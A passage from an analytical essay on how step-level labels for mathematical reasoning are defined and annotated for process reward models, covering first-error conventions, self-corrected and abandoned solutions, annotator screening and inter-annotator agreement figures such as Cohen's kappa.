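The conflict in the last row probably had little effect on the labels of Uesato and colleagues, since grade-school problems offer few reasonable approaches that fail. It would matter more for difficult problems, where even a good solver may have to abandon an approach. The second row matters when PRM800K is used for training. Zheng and colleagues trained a PRM on PRM800K and tested it on ProcessBench. If this PRM gives a low score to a true but poorly explained step, the score may be correct under PRM800K's rule but count as a mistake under ProcessBench's.

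### Scoring the properties separately

Some researchers try to avoid these conflicts by giving each property its own score. *PRMBench* (2025) includes a prompt that has a model rate each step's validity and redundancy from −1 to +1. In the prompt's sample output, one step has a validity of 1.0 and a redundancy of 0.7, so it is completely correct but could mostly be left out. An annotator following the PRM800K instructions would have to give that step a single label, either Great or Okay.

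*Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* derives two such scores from the three existing labels. Let p₊, p₀ and p₋ be the probabilities that a step is positive, neutral or negative. Then

validity = p₊ + p₀

redundancy = p₀

The opening line, with probabilities of 0.28 for positive, 0.70 for neutral and 0.02 for negative, has a validity of 0.98 and a redundancy of 0.70. A whole solution gets the lowest validity and the highest redundancy of any of its steps, so a single bad or useless step can determine its score. The validity score for a single step is the same as the step score Lightman and colleagues used when they counted neutral as positive.

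The formulas only work if "neutral" means that a step is correct but makes no progress. If annotators also used the label for misleading steps, some of those steps receive a high validity score. The method also can't score how well a step is justified, because p₋ includes both poorly explained steps and false ones. Progress is difficult to judge from a single step, and rollout labels use continuations of the solution instead. One version in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) counts a step as correct if any of eight continuations from it reaches the right answer.

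Labels can separate truth from justification only if the annotator or model records the difference when judging the step. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) gives models a template for this. The model marks each outside result that a step uses as confirmed, open or false, and each result needs a proof or a precise source. The model then marks the step itself as verified, open or flawed, and records evidence of any flaw in a separate field. If a step relies on a result that is still open, the model has to state that the argument is only conditionally complete. PRM800K annotators had no equivalent of "open" for an unsupported claim that might be true, and if the claim was too hard to check, the label was Bad.

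## Labels after the first mistake

ProcessBench asks only for the earliest error in a solution because later steps can be ambiguous to label. Zheng and colleagues illustrate this with a model that writes x = 2 when the true value is x = 3, then reasons flawlessly from x = 2 to the end. An annotator could mark the later steps correct because they obey the rules of algebra, or wrong because they rest on a false value of x. Only after a mistake can a step follow from earlier lines and still be false, so annotators who label these steps need a rule for whether to judge the reasoning or the result.

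### Four conventions and one solution

In the second phase of PRM800K, labellers stopped at the first negative step, so later steps have no label. Uesato and colleagues labelled every step from the first major mistake onwards as wrong. Pandit and colleagues count a step in Hard2Verify as wrong if it contains a mistake or derives from one. School examiners often deduct marks only once for a mistake and give credit for later work that follows correctly from the wrong value. Pandit and colleagues reject this approach, which they call "Error Carried Forward" grading, because a competition solution has to be entirely correct to earn full points.

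The following problem shows how much the four conventions differ. If 2x + 1 = 7, what is x² + 5x? Here x = 3, so the answer is 24, but the solution below has a mistake in its second step.

| Step | Stop at the first error | All later steps wrong | Wrong if derived from a mistake | Error carried forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 2x = 6 | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| 2. x = 2 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
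| 3. x² + 5x = x(x + 5) | no label | wrong | correct | correct |
| 4. x + 5 = 7 | no label | wrong | wrong | correct |
| 5. x(x + 5) = 2 × 7 = 14 | no label | wrong | wrong | correct |
| Number of wrong labels | 1 of 2 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The conventions all agree only on the first two steps. Two annotators who agreed on all the mathematics would still label the other three of the five steps differently if one followed Uesato and colleagues' rule and the other carried the error forward. The Hard2Verify rule differs from Uesato and colleagues' rule on one step and from carrying the error forward on two. A checker that marked every step correct would be right on 20% of the steps under Uesato and colleagues' rule and on 80% with the error carried forward.

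The three conventions that label every step can be written as formulas. Let cᵢ be 1 if step i makes no mistake of its own and 0 otherwise, and let yᵢ be the step's label.

All later steps wrong: yᵢ = c₁ × c₂ × … × cᵢ

Wrong if derived from a mistake: yᵢ = cᵢ × (the labels of all earlier steps that step i uses)

Error carried forward: yᵢ = cᵢ

Uesato and colleagues' label describes the whole solution up to that step, so once it turns to 0 it stays 0. The annotator only has to find the first mistake. If later steps are judged with the error carried forward, the annotator has to judge every step. Under the Hard2Verify rule, the annotator also has to work out which earlier steps each step relies on.

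Steps that follow a mistake can be difficult to label. In the ProcessBench problem about cos 568°, the model's third step uses a false formula to arrive at cos(−28°). The fourth step states that cosine is an even function, so cos(−28°) = cos 28°, which is true regardless of the earlier steps. But the step is needed only because of the mistake, and if it means that cos 568° equals cos 28°, it is false. Two careful annotators could apply the Hard2Verify rule to this step and disagree. ProcessBench avoids this problem by leaving the step unlabeled.

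Carrying the error forward can mean judging later steps against lines that contradict each other. In the example, steps 1 and 2 conflict because 2x = 6 and x = 2 together imply 4 = 6. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so every later step would count as "valid given the earlier lines". In practice, an examiner keeps x = 2 and ignores 2x = 6. That works in a short calculation, but in a long proof it may be unclear which of two conflicting claims the later steps build on.

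In Hard2Verify, 780 of the 1,860 steps (42%) are wrong. This total includes both steps that contain a mistake and steps that inherit one, so it is an upper limit on the number of separate mistakes. The dataset also shows that getting most labels right is easier than finding where a solution first fails. When GPT-5 labelled every step, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on correct and on wrong steps) was 86.5%. When Pandit and colleagues used GPT-5's step-by-step labels to locate the first error in each solution, the equivalent figure for whole solutions was 76.7%.

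### Why OpenAI stopped at the first mistake

One of the two reasons Lightman and colleagues give for supervising only up to the first wrong step is that it keeps the comparison with outcome supervision straightforward. Both kinds of label then indicate whether a solution contains a mistake, and the step labels add only the location of the first one. Labels on later steps would give process supervision even more information than outcome supervision, making it harder to tell what caused any difference in results.

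This reasoning assumes that the outcome label matches the correctness of the steps. The assumption fails for false-positive solutions, which pass final-answer checking but which an annotator rejects.

The other reason is human effort. If a problem has no final answer that is easy to check, a person judging whether a solution is correct has to look for its first mistake anyway, so recording the position takes little extra work. Lightman and colleagues acknowledge that most MATH problems do have such an answer, so the argument applies mainly to harder domains.

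Stopping at the first mistake also means annotators read less. The annotator of the five-step solution could stop after two lines. In PRM800K's first phase, annotators spent a lot of time on long, uninteresting solutions, and the second phase removed much of that work. Stopping early also explains why 74.1% of the steps in the second phase are labeled correct although only 13.2% of the solutions end correctly. In a wrong solution, annotators label all the correct steps before the first mistake but none of the steps after it.

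First-error labelling is now a standard option in annotation software. The manual page for the labelling tool Potato, *Process Supervision (PRM Labeling)*, describes it as the default mode. The annotator clicks the first incorrect step, and the program marks all earlier steps correct.

The steps left unlabeled after the first error can make up a large part of a solution. In ProcessBench, wrong solutions to the Omni-MATH problems average 8.6 steps, and many of the first errors in the olympiad-level sets fall between the second and sixth steps. If the first error is in the fourth of nine steps, the last five steps have no labels of their own.

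A first-error label doesn't record how many mistakes a solution contains. If step 4 of the example had read x + 5 = 12, the solution would have reached the correct answer, 2 × 12 = 24, through two errors, but the label would record only x = 2. It also doesn't show whether the rest of the solution was competent work on a wrong value or nonsense, or whether a later step identified the mistake.

PRM800K's second phase is also less useful for testing how well a checker finds errors. Its solutions end at the first wrong step, so a checker would never have to find an error in the middle of a complete solution. Zheng and colleagues therefore counted only 90 complete solutions, all from the first phase's test set, when they compared PRM800K with ProcessBench.

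### Minor defects and fatal errors

First-error labelling can also miss the flaw that invalidates a proof, because model-written proofs often contain a smaller slip before it and the annotator stops there. *AdvancedMathBench*, a July 2026 benchmark of university-level proofs, abandons first-error labelling for this reason.

*AdvancedMathBench* divides errors into fatal and recoverable ones. A fatal error invalidates the overall argument or prevents the proof from reaching its conclusion, for example by proving only one direction of an equivalence. A recoverable error is a local defect, such as a slip in notation or a minor algebraic mistake, that a small correction or extra justification would fix without changing the strategy. Annotators mark the first fatal error and any recoverable errors before it, so labeling continues past recoverable errors but stops at the first fatal one. They also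 write a comment on the whole proof.

One of its examples is a proof that the circle has the shortest perimeter of all smooth closed curves enclosing a given area. In step 5, the model defines a vector that points to the right of the curve but applies a curvature formula meant for one that points to the left. Reversing a sign would fix this, so the experts marked it recoverable. In step 9, the last step, the model concludes that the circle is the minimum. It has shown that a minimising curve would have to be a circle, but not that one exists. The experts marked this as the first fatal error.

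Under the PRM800K instructions, labellers would probably have marked step 5 Bad for the misapplied formula and stopped there. The record would then show a sign convention as the mistake and omit the gap in the argument. Uesato and colleagues ask for the first *major* mistake, but they define this to include any step whose information is incorrect, so step 5 could also qualify.

The new distinction also needs judgement. A minimising curve does exist, so one could call the gap in step 9 a missing justification, which is recoverable under the protocol if it is small. But the experts considered the justification essential to the argument. Annotators who are unsure whether an error is fatal, recoverable or no error at all must flag the case for discussion.

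The distinction also has little effect on the benchmark's overall verdict. Under the protocol, recoverable errors don't necessarily invalidate a proof, but a proof counts as fully correct only if it has neither kind of error, so a proof with one notation slip is grouped with the incorrect proofs. The separate positions are still useful for judging whether a model found the error that mattered.

### Solutions that correct themselves

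Suppose the five-step solution has a sixth line: "Wait, 2x = 6 means x = 3, so x(x + 5) = 3 × 8 = 24." This line corrects the mistake and reaches the right final answer. Under Uesato and colleagues' rule, it is still labeled wrong because the steps so far include an error. A PRM800K annotator would never have reached it. Under the Hard2Verify rule, the line is correct because it relies on steps 1 and 3 and not on the mistake.

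This mattered little when models rarely went back over their work, but newer reasoning models do so constantly. *Beyond the First Error* counts words such as "reconsider" and "rethink" in long solutions and finds an average of 5.7 per MATH solution and 12 per solution to problems from the AIME, a harder American competition. It proposes two rules for steps that come after a mistake:

- Error propagation: a step is wrong if it builds on the mistake without correcting it or starting a new approach.
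- Error cessation: a step is correct if it corrects the mistake or starts a new approach that is free of error.

The withdrawn step x = 2 still counts as wrong, steps 4 and 5 are wrong because they carry an earlier mistake forward, and the sixth line is correct. Neither rule covers the factorisation in step 3, because it doesn't build on the mistake, correct it or start again.

To see how existing PRMs handle such solutions, the researchers compared solutions that had no wrong steps with solutions that had wrong steps the model later corrected. All of the solutions had the right final answer. The table gives the share of solutions that each PRM judged correct.

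| PRM | No wrong steps | Wrong steps, later corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| MathShepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

The drop shows that these PRMs penalise mistakes that are later corrected. The researchers treat this as an error by the PRMs, but whether it is one depends on how the labels define a correct solution. Lightman and colleagues define a solution's score as the probability that every step is correct, and by that definition a PRM should give a self-corrected solution a low score.

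The researchers then trained a PRM with the new rules. They used OpenAI's o1 model to label the steps because human annotation of so many long solutions would have been expensive. People who checked a sample accepted o1's verdict and explanation for 96.3% of steps. When the PRM picked one of 64 solutions to each MATH problem, it chose one with the right answer for 81.6% of problems, compared with 77.8% for the best existing PRM in the comparison. These PRMs differed in many ways besides the labelling rule.

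A more controlled experiment varied only how much of each solution was labeled. One PRM was trained on labels for every step, and another on the same solutions labeled only up to the first error. A third also used first-error labels, but with enough extra solutions to match the first PRM's total number of step labels. The table gives the share of 500 MATH problems for which each PRM chose a correct answer.

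| Solutions to choose from | First-error labels | First-error labels, extra solutions | Labels on all steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 76.4% | 77.0% | 78.6% |
| 16 | 77.4% | 78.8% | 77.6% |
| 32 | 77.6% | 79.2% | 78.6% |
| 64 | 78.0% | 79.2% | 79.2% |

On MATH, when the solutions were the same, labels on all steps gave better results than labels that stopped at the first mistake in every comparison, by 0.2 to 2.2 points. When the number of labels was the same, labels on all steps did better once and worse twice. Most of the benefit on MATH therefore seems to come from having more labels, and a project could get much the same result by labelling the early steps of more solutions. On 30 AIME problems, labels on all steps did better in every comparison, but only by one or two problems.

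### Abandoned attempts

A model can also drop an approach that contains no mistake. This is sensible if the approach was hopeless but wastes effort if it would have worked, even though the step where the model gives up may state nothing false. To label that step, an annotator has to know whether the approach would have worked.

*ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies such decisions in logic puzzles, arithmetic puzzles and planning tasks. Its system turns a model's reasoning into a tree, with a branch for each assumption the model tries. For these tasks, a program can calculate whether a branch could still lead to a correct solution. In one logic puzzle, the model abandons its second case at step 86 while that case could still work, and the system labels this a failure. At step 113, the model abandons the first case after ruling it out, and the system labels this justified. Both steps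 contain phrases that signal a change of approach, so the wording alone doesn't distinguish them.

The rules also allow for earlier errors in some cases. When the model checks one of its own results, the system grades the check's conclusion against what the model had already written rather than against the truth, so a valid check based on a false premise does not count as a second error.

Four language-processing researchers reviewed 422 flagged steps, each shown with the surrounding text. For 11 of the possible abandonments, about an eighth of those drawn, they couldn't tell from the text whether the abandoned branch was still workable. Li and colleagues then showed them the path that led to the branch and the program's verdict on it. The annotators settled 9 of the 11 cases and agreed with the program on 7, though they may have partly deferred to its verdict because they saw it first.

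Even with this help, they confirmed only 14 of the 44 abandonments flagged by the system that they were able to decide. They confirmed 27 of 34 steps flagged for deriving something that the earlier results did not permit. Only one person read each case, so these figures don't show how often two annotators would have agreed.

After adjusting for length and task, solutions in which the model abandoned a workable branch had only 1.07 times the odds of ending incorrectly. Leaving the branch did waste text. In the median case, the model wrote about a fifth of its solution outside the branch before returning to it, if it returned at all. Labeling such a step "wrong" would put this inefficiency in the same category as a false calculation.

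Li and colleagues exclude mathematical proofs from their study because it is not well defined whether a branch of a proof is still workable. For most proofs, no program can determine whether an abandoned approach could succeed, so an annotator would have to find out, which may mean completing the proof.

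## How annotators are screened and how far they agree

Even with a clear rule, a label depends on who applies it. When DeepMind recruited people to check solutions to grade-school problems, fewer than a quarter of the candidates passed the entry test. Annotators who pass such tests mostly agree about grade-school solutions with a wrong final answer, but they agree much less about whether a solution with the right answer contains a mistake, or about where a long proof first fails.

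### Choosing the annotators

Uesato and colleagues built DeepMind's entry test from model solutions in which three of the researchers agreed on the first major mistake. Candidates had to label at least three out of four such solutions correctly, and 21 of the 91 passed.

A test of four questions lets some weak annotators through. If a candidate labels each solution correctly with probability p, the chance of passing is

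p⁴ + 4p³(1 − p)

An annotator who is right 90% of the time has about a 95% chance of passing the screening test, but one who is right only 60% of the time still has a 48% chance. Uesato and colleagues therefore had a second person label 20% of the training problems, and removed any annotator whose agreement with the others was below 75%. Four of the 21 annotators were below this threshold, and a manual review of the disagreements found that these four had usually made the errors. Removing them eliminated 21% of the training labels and reduced the number of labelled problems from 675 to 530.

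OpenAI used a longer test. Before the second phase of PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues gave every labeller 30 gold questions and admitted only those who agreed with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time. If each question counts as right or wrong, this means at least 23 out of 30, and someone who is right 60% of the time would have about a 4% chance of passing. After admission, OpenAI mixed 10 to 20 more gold questions into the labellers' ordinary work in each of the ten rounds of data collection. It used the results to remove labellers whose work had declined too much and to write teaching material about common mistakes.

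For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues recruited experts with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics and required them to complete a tutorial and pass an exam. Olympiad-level problems, which account for 2,000 of the benchmark's 3,400 solutions, call for this expertise, though grade-school problems don't.

Gold questions tend to cover clear cases because researchers have to fix the right label in advance. DeepMind, for example, used only solutions on which three researchers agreed. An annotator who passes can find a clear mistake, but may still judge a missing explanation differently from the next annotator. OpenAI allowed for such differences by marking every step that an annotator could reasonably call incorrect. That makes the test fairer, but two annotators who consistently choose different steps can both pass.

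Continued testing and teaching also bring labellers closer to the researchers' own reading of the rules. A project needs this for consistent labels, but it means that high agreement among trained labellers partly reflects how well they learned the instructions. Outsiders with the same mathematical ability might agree less.

### What annotators see alongside the solution

Some ProcessBench problems are hard even for doctoral students in mathematics. The expert annotators only had to check solutions, but they hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem themselves, which made them slower and less accurate. After hearing from the annotators, Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions and answers, but still told them to verify the model's solution step by step.

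An annotator who is given a reference may compare the solution with it instead of checking the reasoning. A valid step that does not appear in the reference can then look wrong, and a faulty step that resembles the reference can look right. DeepMind's annotators showed the first tendency when they wrote corrections that followed the reference too closely. *How to Use the Grading Tool*, a guide for people who grade AI-written proofs for INSAIT, a research institute in Sofia, warns that the reference solutions were extracted automatically and that some will be wrong. Graders can report a faulty reference and are told to accept any valid proof.

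OpenAI's labellers were given only the final answer, but that was enough to tell them whether to expect a mistake. About 87% of the solutions in PRM800K's second phase end in a wrong answer, so labellers would soon have learned to look for an error in nearly every solution. A labeller who finds no error in a solution with a wrong answer has good reason to reread it, but may also mark a sound step as wrong because it looks unfamiliar. When the answer is right, labellers may be tempted to read less carefully. Giving labellers a reference solution carries the same risk, because it includes the answer.

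For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues discarded any solution whose final answer was marked wrong but in which the experts found no wrong step. This happened in fewer than 1% of cases, mostly with olympiad-level problems. In each case, either the experts had missed a mistake despite having the reference solution, or the reference answer was wrong.

None of these projects reports having people label the same solutions with and without a reference, so the size of either bias is unknown.

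### How Cohen's kappa works

The simplest measure of reliability is the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. This share can be high even if they are guessing. Suppose two annotators each flag 10% of solutions as wrong at random. They will both flag 1% of the solutions and both pass 81%, so they agree on 82%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Let pₒ be the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. Then

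κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

If there are only two labels, and the annotators flag shares a and b of the solutions, then

pₑ = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

The two annotators who guess agree on 82% of solutions, which is the rate expected by chance, so their kappa is 0. If each still flagged 10% of solutions but they agreed on 91%, their kappa would be 0.5, because 91% is halfway between chance agreement and perfect agreement.

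### Why 87% agreement can mean a kappa of 0.34

Uesato and colleagues measured agreement on two sets of solutions and got very different results.

| | Training solutions | Evaluation solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Right and wrong | Right only |
| What they compared | Position of the first major mistake, if any | Whether the whole solution is free of major mistakes |
| Agreement | 92% | 87% |
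| Cohen's kappa | 0.915 | 0.34 |

On the training solutions, chance agreement is low because annotators can choose any step or "no mistake". The published figures imply that it was only about 6%, which seems too low for solutions of about six lines. This hardly affects the conclusion, because kappa would still have been 0.90 if chance agreement had been 20%.

The evaluation figures need more unpacking. Rearranging the formula gives the chance agreement:

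pₑ = (pₒ − κ) / (1 − κ) = (0.87 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34) ≈ 0.80

Two annotators who flagged solutions at random would therefore have agreed on 80% of them, and the real annotators agreed on only 7 points more. If both flag the same share q, then

q² + (1 − q)² ≈ 0.80

which gives q ≈ 0.11, so each annotator flags about 11% of the solutions. They disagree on 13%, and half of these disagreements come from each annotator. For 1,000 solutions, the numbers would look like this:

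| | Second annotator flags it | Second annotator passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator flags it | 46 | 65 | 111 |
| First annotator passes it | 65 | 824 | 889 |
| Total | 111 | 889 | 1,000 |

The two annotators agree on 870 solutions, but they both pass 824 of these. When one annotator flags a solution, the other also flags it in only 46 of 111 cases (about 41%). Guessing would produce only about 12 shared flags. The error rates that Uesato and colleagues published for their ten models suggest an even smaller overlap, about 30% when averaged over the models.

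So if one annotator reports a mistake in a solution with the right answer, a second annotator will disagree more than half the time. The calculation can't show which of them is right. A second annotator probably wouldn't have repeated the plainly dubious flags, such as the one on the blank line in the sea-creature problem. Other flags may mark real mistakes that the second annotator missed.

Uesato and colleagues attribute the difference between the two sets to the kind of mistake. A solution with a wrong final answer often contains one fairly clear error, but when the answer is right, it can be harder to tell whether an intermediate step is wrong. This explanation fits their rule, which asks for a "major" mistake, because annotators can see the same oddity and disagree about whether it is major. The entry test would not have revealed such disagreement because it consisted of solutions whose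 first mistake was beyond dispute.

DeepMind's screened annotators were therefore much less consistent on solutions with right answers, which are the ones where final-answer checking can't help.

### A kappa of 0.93 on similar solutions

Khalifa, Logeswaran and colleagues (2023) obtained far higher agreement on almost the same task in *GRACE*, which introduces a method for steering a model towards correct steps as it writes. To evaluate the method, they had people look for major mistakes in GSM8K solutions with correct final answers. They used DeepMind's definition of a major mistake and showed annotators the reference solution. Two annotators labelled 100 solutions with a kappa of 0.93, and one of them then worked alone to label all 400 solutions in the evaluation.

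This kappa probably depends on a handful of solutions. The annotator found mistakes in 9% of the solutions written without the new method and 5% of those written with it, or 7% overall. If one annotator in the trial of 100 flagged seven solutions and the other flagged the same seven plus one more, kappa would be 0.93. With one more disagreement, it would be about 0.85. This assumes that Khalifa and colleagues calculated kappa on whether a solution had a mistake, and that mistakes were about as common in the trial as in the full set.

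DeepMind's figure is the better guide to how far a group of hired annotators will agree, because it comes from a much larger evaluation, with about 200 solutions from each of ten models. Khalifa and colleagues had only two annotators, who may have shared an understanding of the task that a larger group would lack. The models in their study were also smaller than DeepMind's and may have made more obvious mistakes. Their figure still shows that annotators can agree closely on solutions with right answers.

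### Three to five experts per solution

For ProcessBench, three experts independently looked for the first wrong step in each solution. If all three agreed, their answer became the label. Otherwise, Zheng and colleagues added a fourth expert and, if necessary, a fifth, until three agreed. If no three of the five agreed, the researchers discarded the solution. They discarded about 30% of all solutions during annotation.

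The table shows how many experts it took to get three matching results for the remaining solutions. OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH are the two olympiad-level collections.

| Problems | Final label | First three agreed | Needed a fourth | Needed a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | No wrong step | 95.9% | 3.6% | 0.5% |
| GSM8K | Wrong step | 66.7% | 21.3% | 12.1% |
| MATH | No wrong step | 91.9% | 4.7% | 3.4% |
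| MATH | Wrong step | 59.4% | 24.4% | 16.2% |
| OlympiadBench | No wrong step | 85.0% | 9.1% | 5.9% |
| OlympiadBench | Wrong step | 52.8% | 24.1% | 23.1% |
| Omni-MATH | No wrong step | 80.1% | 13.7% | 6.2% |
| Omni-MATH | Wrong step | 47.8% | 25.6% | 26.6% |

Experts agree less as the problems get harder, and at every difficulty level they agree much less on faulty solutions than on correct ones. Part of the gap between faulty and correct solutions arises because there is only one way to label a solution as having no wrong step, while the error in a faulty solution of eight or nine steps could be placed at any of them. Two experts can therefore both know that a solution fails and still give different labels. Experts also choose "no wrong step" when they overlook a mistake, so some of the agreement on correct solutions could come from experts who all missed the same one.

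The share of faulty solutions that still reach the right final answer also rises, from about 3% in GSM8K (7 of 207) to about 34% in Omni-MATH (259 of 759). DeepMind's annotators found it hard to agree on a mistake in such solutions. The falling consensus may therefore reflect both harder mathematics and a larger share of subtle mistakes, and the published table doesn't separate the two.

When a label needed a fifth expert, two of the five disagreed with it. This happened for about 200 of the 759 faulty Omni-MATH solutions and roughly 15% of the whole benchmark. If a PRM's answer differs from the label on one of these solutions, it may well match the answer of the two dissenting experts.

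The first three experts agreed on about 66% of the 3,400 solutions that Zheng and colleagues kept, but on a smaller share of all the solutions they read. If the kept solutions make up 70% of the total, and the first three experts hardly ever agreed on a discarded one, they agreed on about 46% overall.

Any two of the first three experts, all with doctoral-level knowledge, agreed on average for an estimated 50% to 64% of the solutions. All three gave the same result for 46% of the solutions, so all three pairs matched. For the other 54%, at most one of the three pairs could match. The upper estimate assumes that one pair always did, which gives 0.46 + 0.54/3, or about 64%. The lower estimate, about 50%, counts a matching pair only where the table guarantees one, which is when a fourth expert settled the label.

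DeepMind's annotators agreed 92% of the time on essentially the same question. They had less mathematical training but much easier problems, and the figure leaves out the four weakest annotators. On ProcessBench's GSM8K solutions, the same estimate gives 85% to 87%, even excluding the discarded solutions. So recruiting better-qualified annotators doesn't seem to make up for harder problems.

### University-level proofs

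The most detailed recent figures come from Fang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks*. They trained models on material from 2,118 mathematics textbooks and tested them on 300 textbook exercises in six university subjects, including topology and abstract algebra. Most of the exercises ask for a proof. A language model graded the answers, and people checked a sample of 600 to see how reliable the grading was.

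The annotators had doctorates in mathematics or comparable qualifications, with expertise in the subject they were assigned. They saw the exercise, a reference solution and the model's answer divided into numbered steps. The instructions described the reference as an anchor, and allowed other methods, a different order of steps and valid shortcuts. Annotators gave each answer one of four labels:

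- fully correct
- correct, with a flaw in style, notation or presentation that does not affect the mathematics
- containing a substantive error
- impossible to judge, because of a defect in the exercise, the reference or the answer.

If an answer contained a substantive error, the annotator also recorded the first step containing one, chose an error category such as "missing hypothesis" or "theorem misuse", and wrote a short justification. Every label had a confidence rating of high, medium or low.

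Fang and colleagues hid which model had written each answer, how they had trained it and what the automatic grader had decided. Some evidence supports such precautions. In the interview study *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof*, nine mathematicians read arguments presented as the work of either fellow mathematicians or undergraduates, and their evaluations of identical arguments changed with the supposed author. An annotator who knows that a weak model wrote a proof might similarly be less willing to fill in its gaps.

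One annotator labelled all 600 answers, and a second independently labelled 180 of them. The table compares their labels on these 180 answers, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Agreement on whether to accept the answer | 89.4% [84.9, 93.1] |
| Cohen's kappa for this decision | 0.771 [0.687, 0.842] |
| Same first error step, when both reject | 52.8% [43.2, 62.1] |
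| First error steps at most one apart, when both reject | 76.9% [68.5, 84.1] |

The agreement of 89.4% is only slightly higher than DeepMind's 87%, but kappa is more than twice as high, mainly because the samples have different shares of wrong solutions. People rejected about half of the textbook answers, while DeepMind's annotators flagged only about one solution in nine. If DeepMind's annotators had agreed on 89.4% of their solutions while flagging the same share, their kappa would have been 0.46.

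Flags also differ in how often a second annotator agrees with them. If each of Fang and colleagues' expert annotators of textbook proofs rejected half of the answers and they disagreed on 10.6%, then the second expert also rejected about 89% of the answers that the first rejected. The comparable figure for DeepMind was 41%.

Finding the exact step is much harder. When both experts rejected a proof, they chose the same first error only about half the time, and in nearly a quarter of cases their choices were at least two steps apart. If the experts both accepted about 45% of the proofs, both rejected another 45%, and chose the same step in 53% of the shared rejections, they gave the same result for about 68% of the proofs, which is comparable to the figures from DeepMind and ProcessBench.

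Some of the near misses may come from how the answers were divided. If a model had not numbered its steps, a program split its answer at blank lines. An error that spans two paragraphs, such as an assumption stated in one and misused in the next, could then reasonably be marked in either. This explanation works less well for choices two or more steps apart, where one expert probably overlooked or excused something that the other considered a substantive error.

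Disagreement about the location of the first error matters for process supervision because a PRM learns from that location. Suppose two experts agree that a proof fails, but one marks step 4 as the first error and the other marks step 7. Under first-error labelling, the first expert's labels are correct for steps 1 to 3 and wrong for step 4, while the second expert's are correct for steps 1 to 6 and wrong for step 7. The PRM therefore receives contradictory labels for step 4.

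A third expert decided every case where annotators disagreed about whether to accept an answer, or where an annotator found the answer impossible to judge or labelled it with low confidence. The protocol doesn't require this review when two annotators reject an answer for errors in different steps. That makes sense for checking an automatic grader that accepts or rejects whole answers, but a project collecting step labels would also have to resolve these cases.

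### Why the published figures are too high

Researchers calculated most published agreement figures after removing some of the disagreement. At DeepMind, Uesato and colleagues calculated their 92% after dropping the four annotators who agreed least with the others. They used the same doubly labelled problems to decide whom to drop and to measure agreement among the rest. They acknowledge that this biases the estimate upwards, but expect the effect to be small because annotators fell fairly clearly into high-agreement and low-agreement groups.

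That is a reasonable defence of the figure as a description of the remaining labels, but the figure is less useful for predicting how well people who pass an entry test will agree in a new project. The four annotators supplied 21% of the labels. If they had the same share of the doubly labelled problems, they were involved in 21% to 42% of the comparisons, depending on how often they were paired with each other. Their agreement was below 75%, so including them would have reduced the overall figure to at most 85% to 88%.

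DeepMind left out problems that annotators had flagged as ambiguous, and ProcessBench left out solutions on which no three of the five experts agreed. These exclusions make the remaining labels more trustworthy, but they also remove the cases that would show how often a careful reader can't settle on one label. A PRM's ProcessBench score therefore measures its performance only on solutions where experts eventually agreed.

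Lightman and colleagues report the threshold that PRM800K labellers had to meet on gold questions, but not how often two labellers agreed. Labellers could meet this threshold and still disagree often. If two labellers each match the gold label on 75% of questions and their errors are independent, both match it on only 56%. If each matches it on 90%, both match it on 81%. These figures don't estimate agreement across the dataset, because most labellers presumably exceeded the threshold and gold questions are not typical solutions.

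No one appears to have published an agreement figure for PRM800K since, although the data should allow one, because OpenAI gave the same quality-control questions to different labellers and released their labels along with the rest. The closest thing to an outside assessment is in *VersaPRM* (2025), which describes a PRM for many subjects besides mathematics, trained on labels from a language model. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, they agreed with the language model on 83% of the solutions it had labelled as correct and 70% of those it had labelled as containing an error. They call this accuracy comparable to that of PRM800K. Even if they are right, the comparison doesn't measure how often OpenAI's labellers agreed with each other.

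### Carelessness or different standards

Two annotators can disagree because one missed something or because they judged the same step differently. More annotators will catch what one person missed, but they won't settle a disagreement about how much a proof has to explain.

There is good evidence that some annotators were careless, or at least not skilled enough. DeepMind's researchers looked at the disagreements of their four weakest annotators and found ordinary errors. Agreement also differed sharply between annotators, as one would expect if a few people were doing poor work. If everyone had read carefully but applied slightly different standards, the differences would probably have been more gradual.

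Differences in skill don't fully explain why annotators disagree. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues asked 109 research-active mathematicians whether a purported proof in undergraduate calculus was valid (*On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, 2013). The mathematicians disagreed substantially, even though the material was far below their professional level. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument, and those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it.

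The difference between the fields suggests that mathematicians learn different standards from their work. The difference in confidence is harder to interpret. Someone who rejects a proof can usually point to a particular flaw, while someone who accepts it can only report not having found one. Some who accepted the argument may have noticed the flaw and considered it harmless, while others may have missed it, and a verdict of valid or invalid doesn't distinguish between them.

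Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, found more agreement. They asked 94 mathematicians whether each of five arguments qualified as a proof. There was a strong consensus that typical proofs using standard methods of inference were valid. The mathematicians disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one, but they regarded both as atypical and knew that many colleagues might judge them differently.

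These results are compatible, because Weber and Czocher found consensus on proofs that mathematicians accepted, while Inglis and colleagues chose an argument whose validity was open to dispute. Similarly, ProcessBench's experts usually agreed at once about solutions without a wrong step and had much more trouble with faulty ones. The comparison is loose, since these experts also had to locate the error, but it suggests that agreement on sound proofs is a poor guide to agreement on flawed ones. Annotators spend much of their time on flawed solutions, particularly in a dataset like PRM800K.

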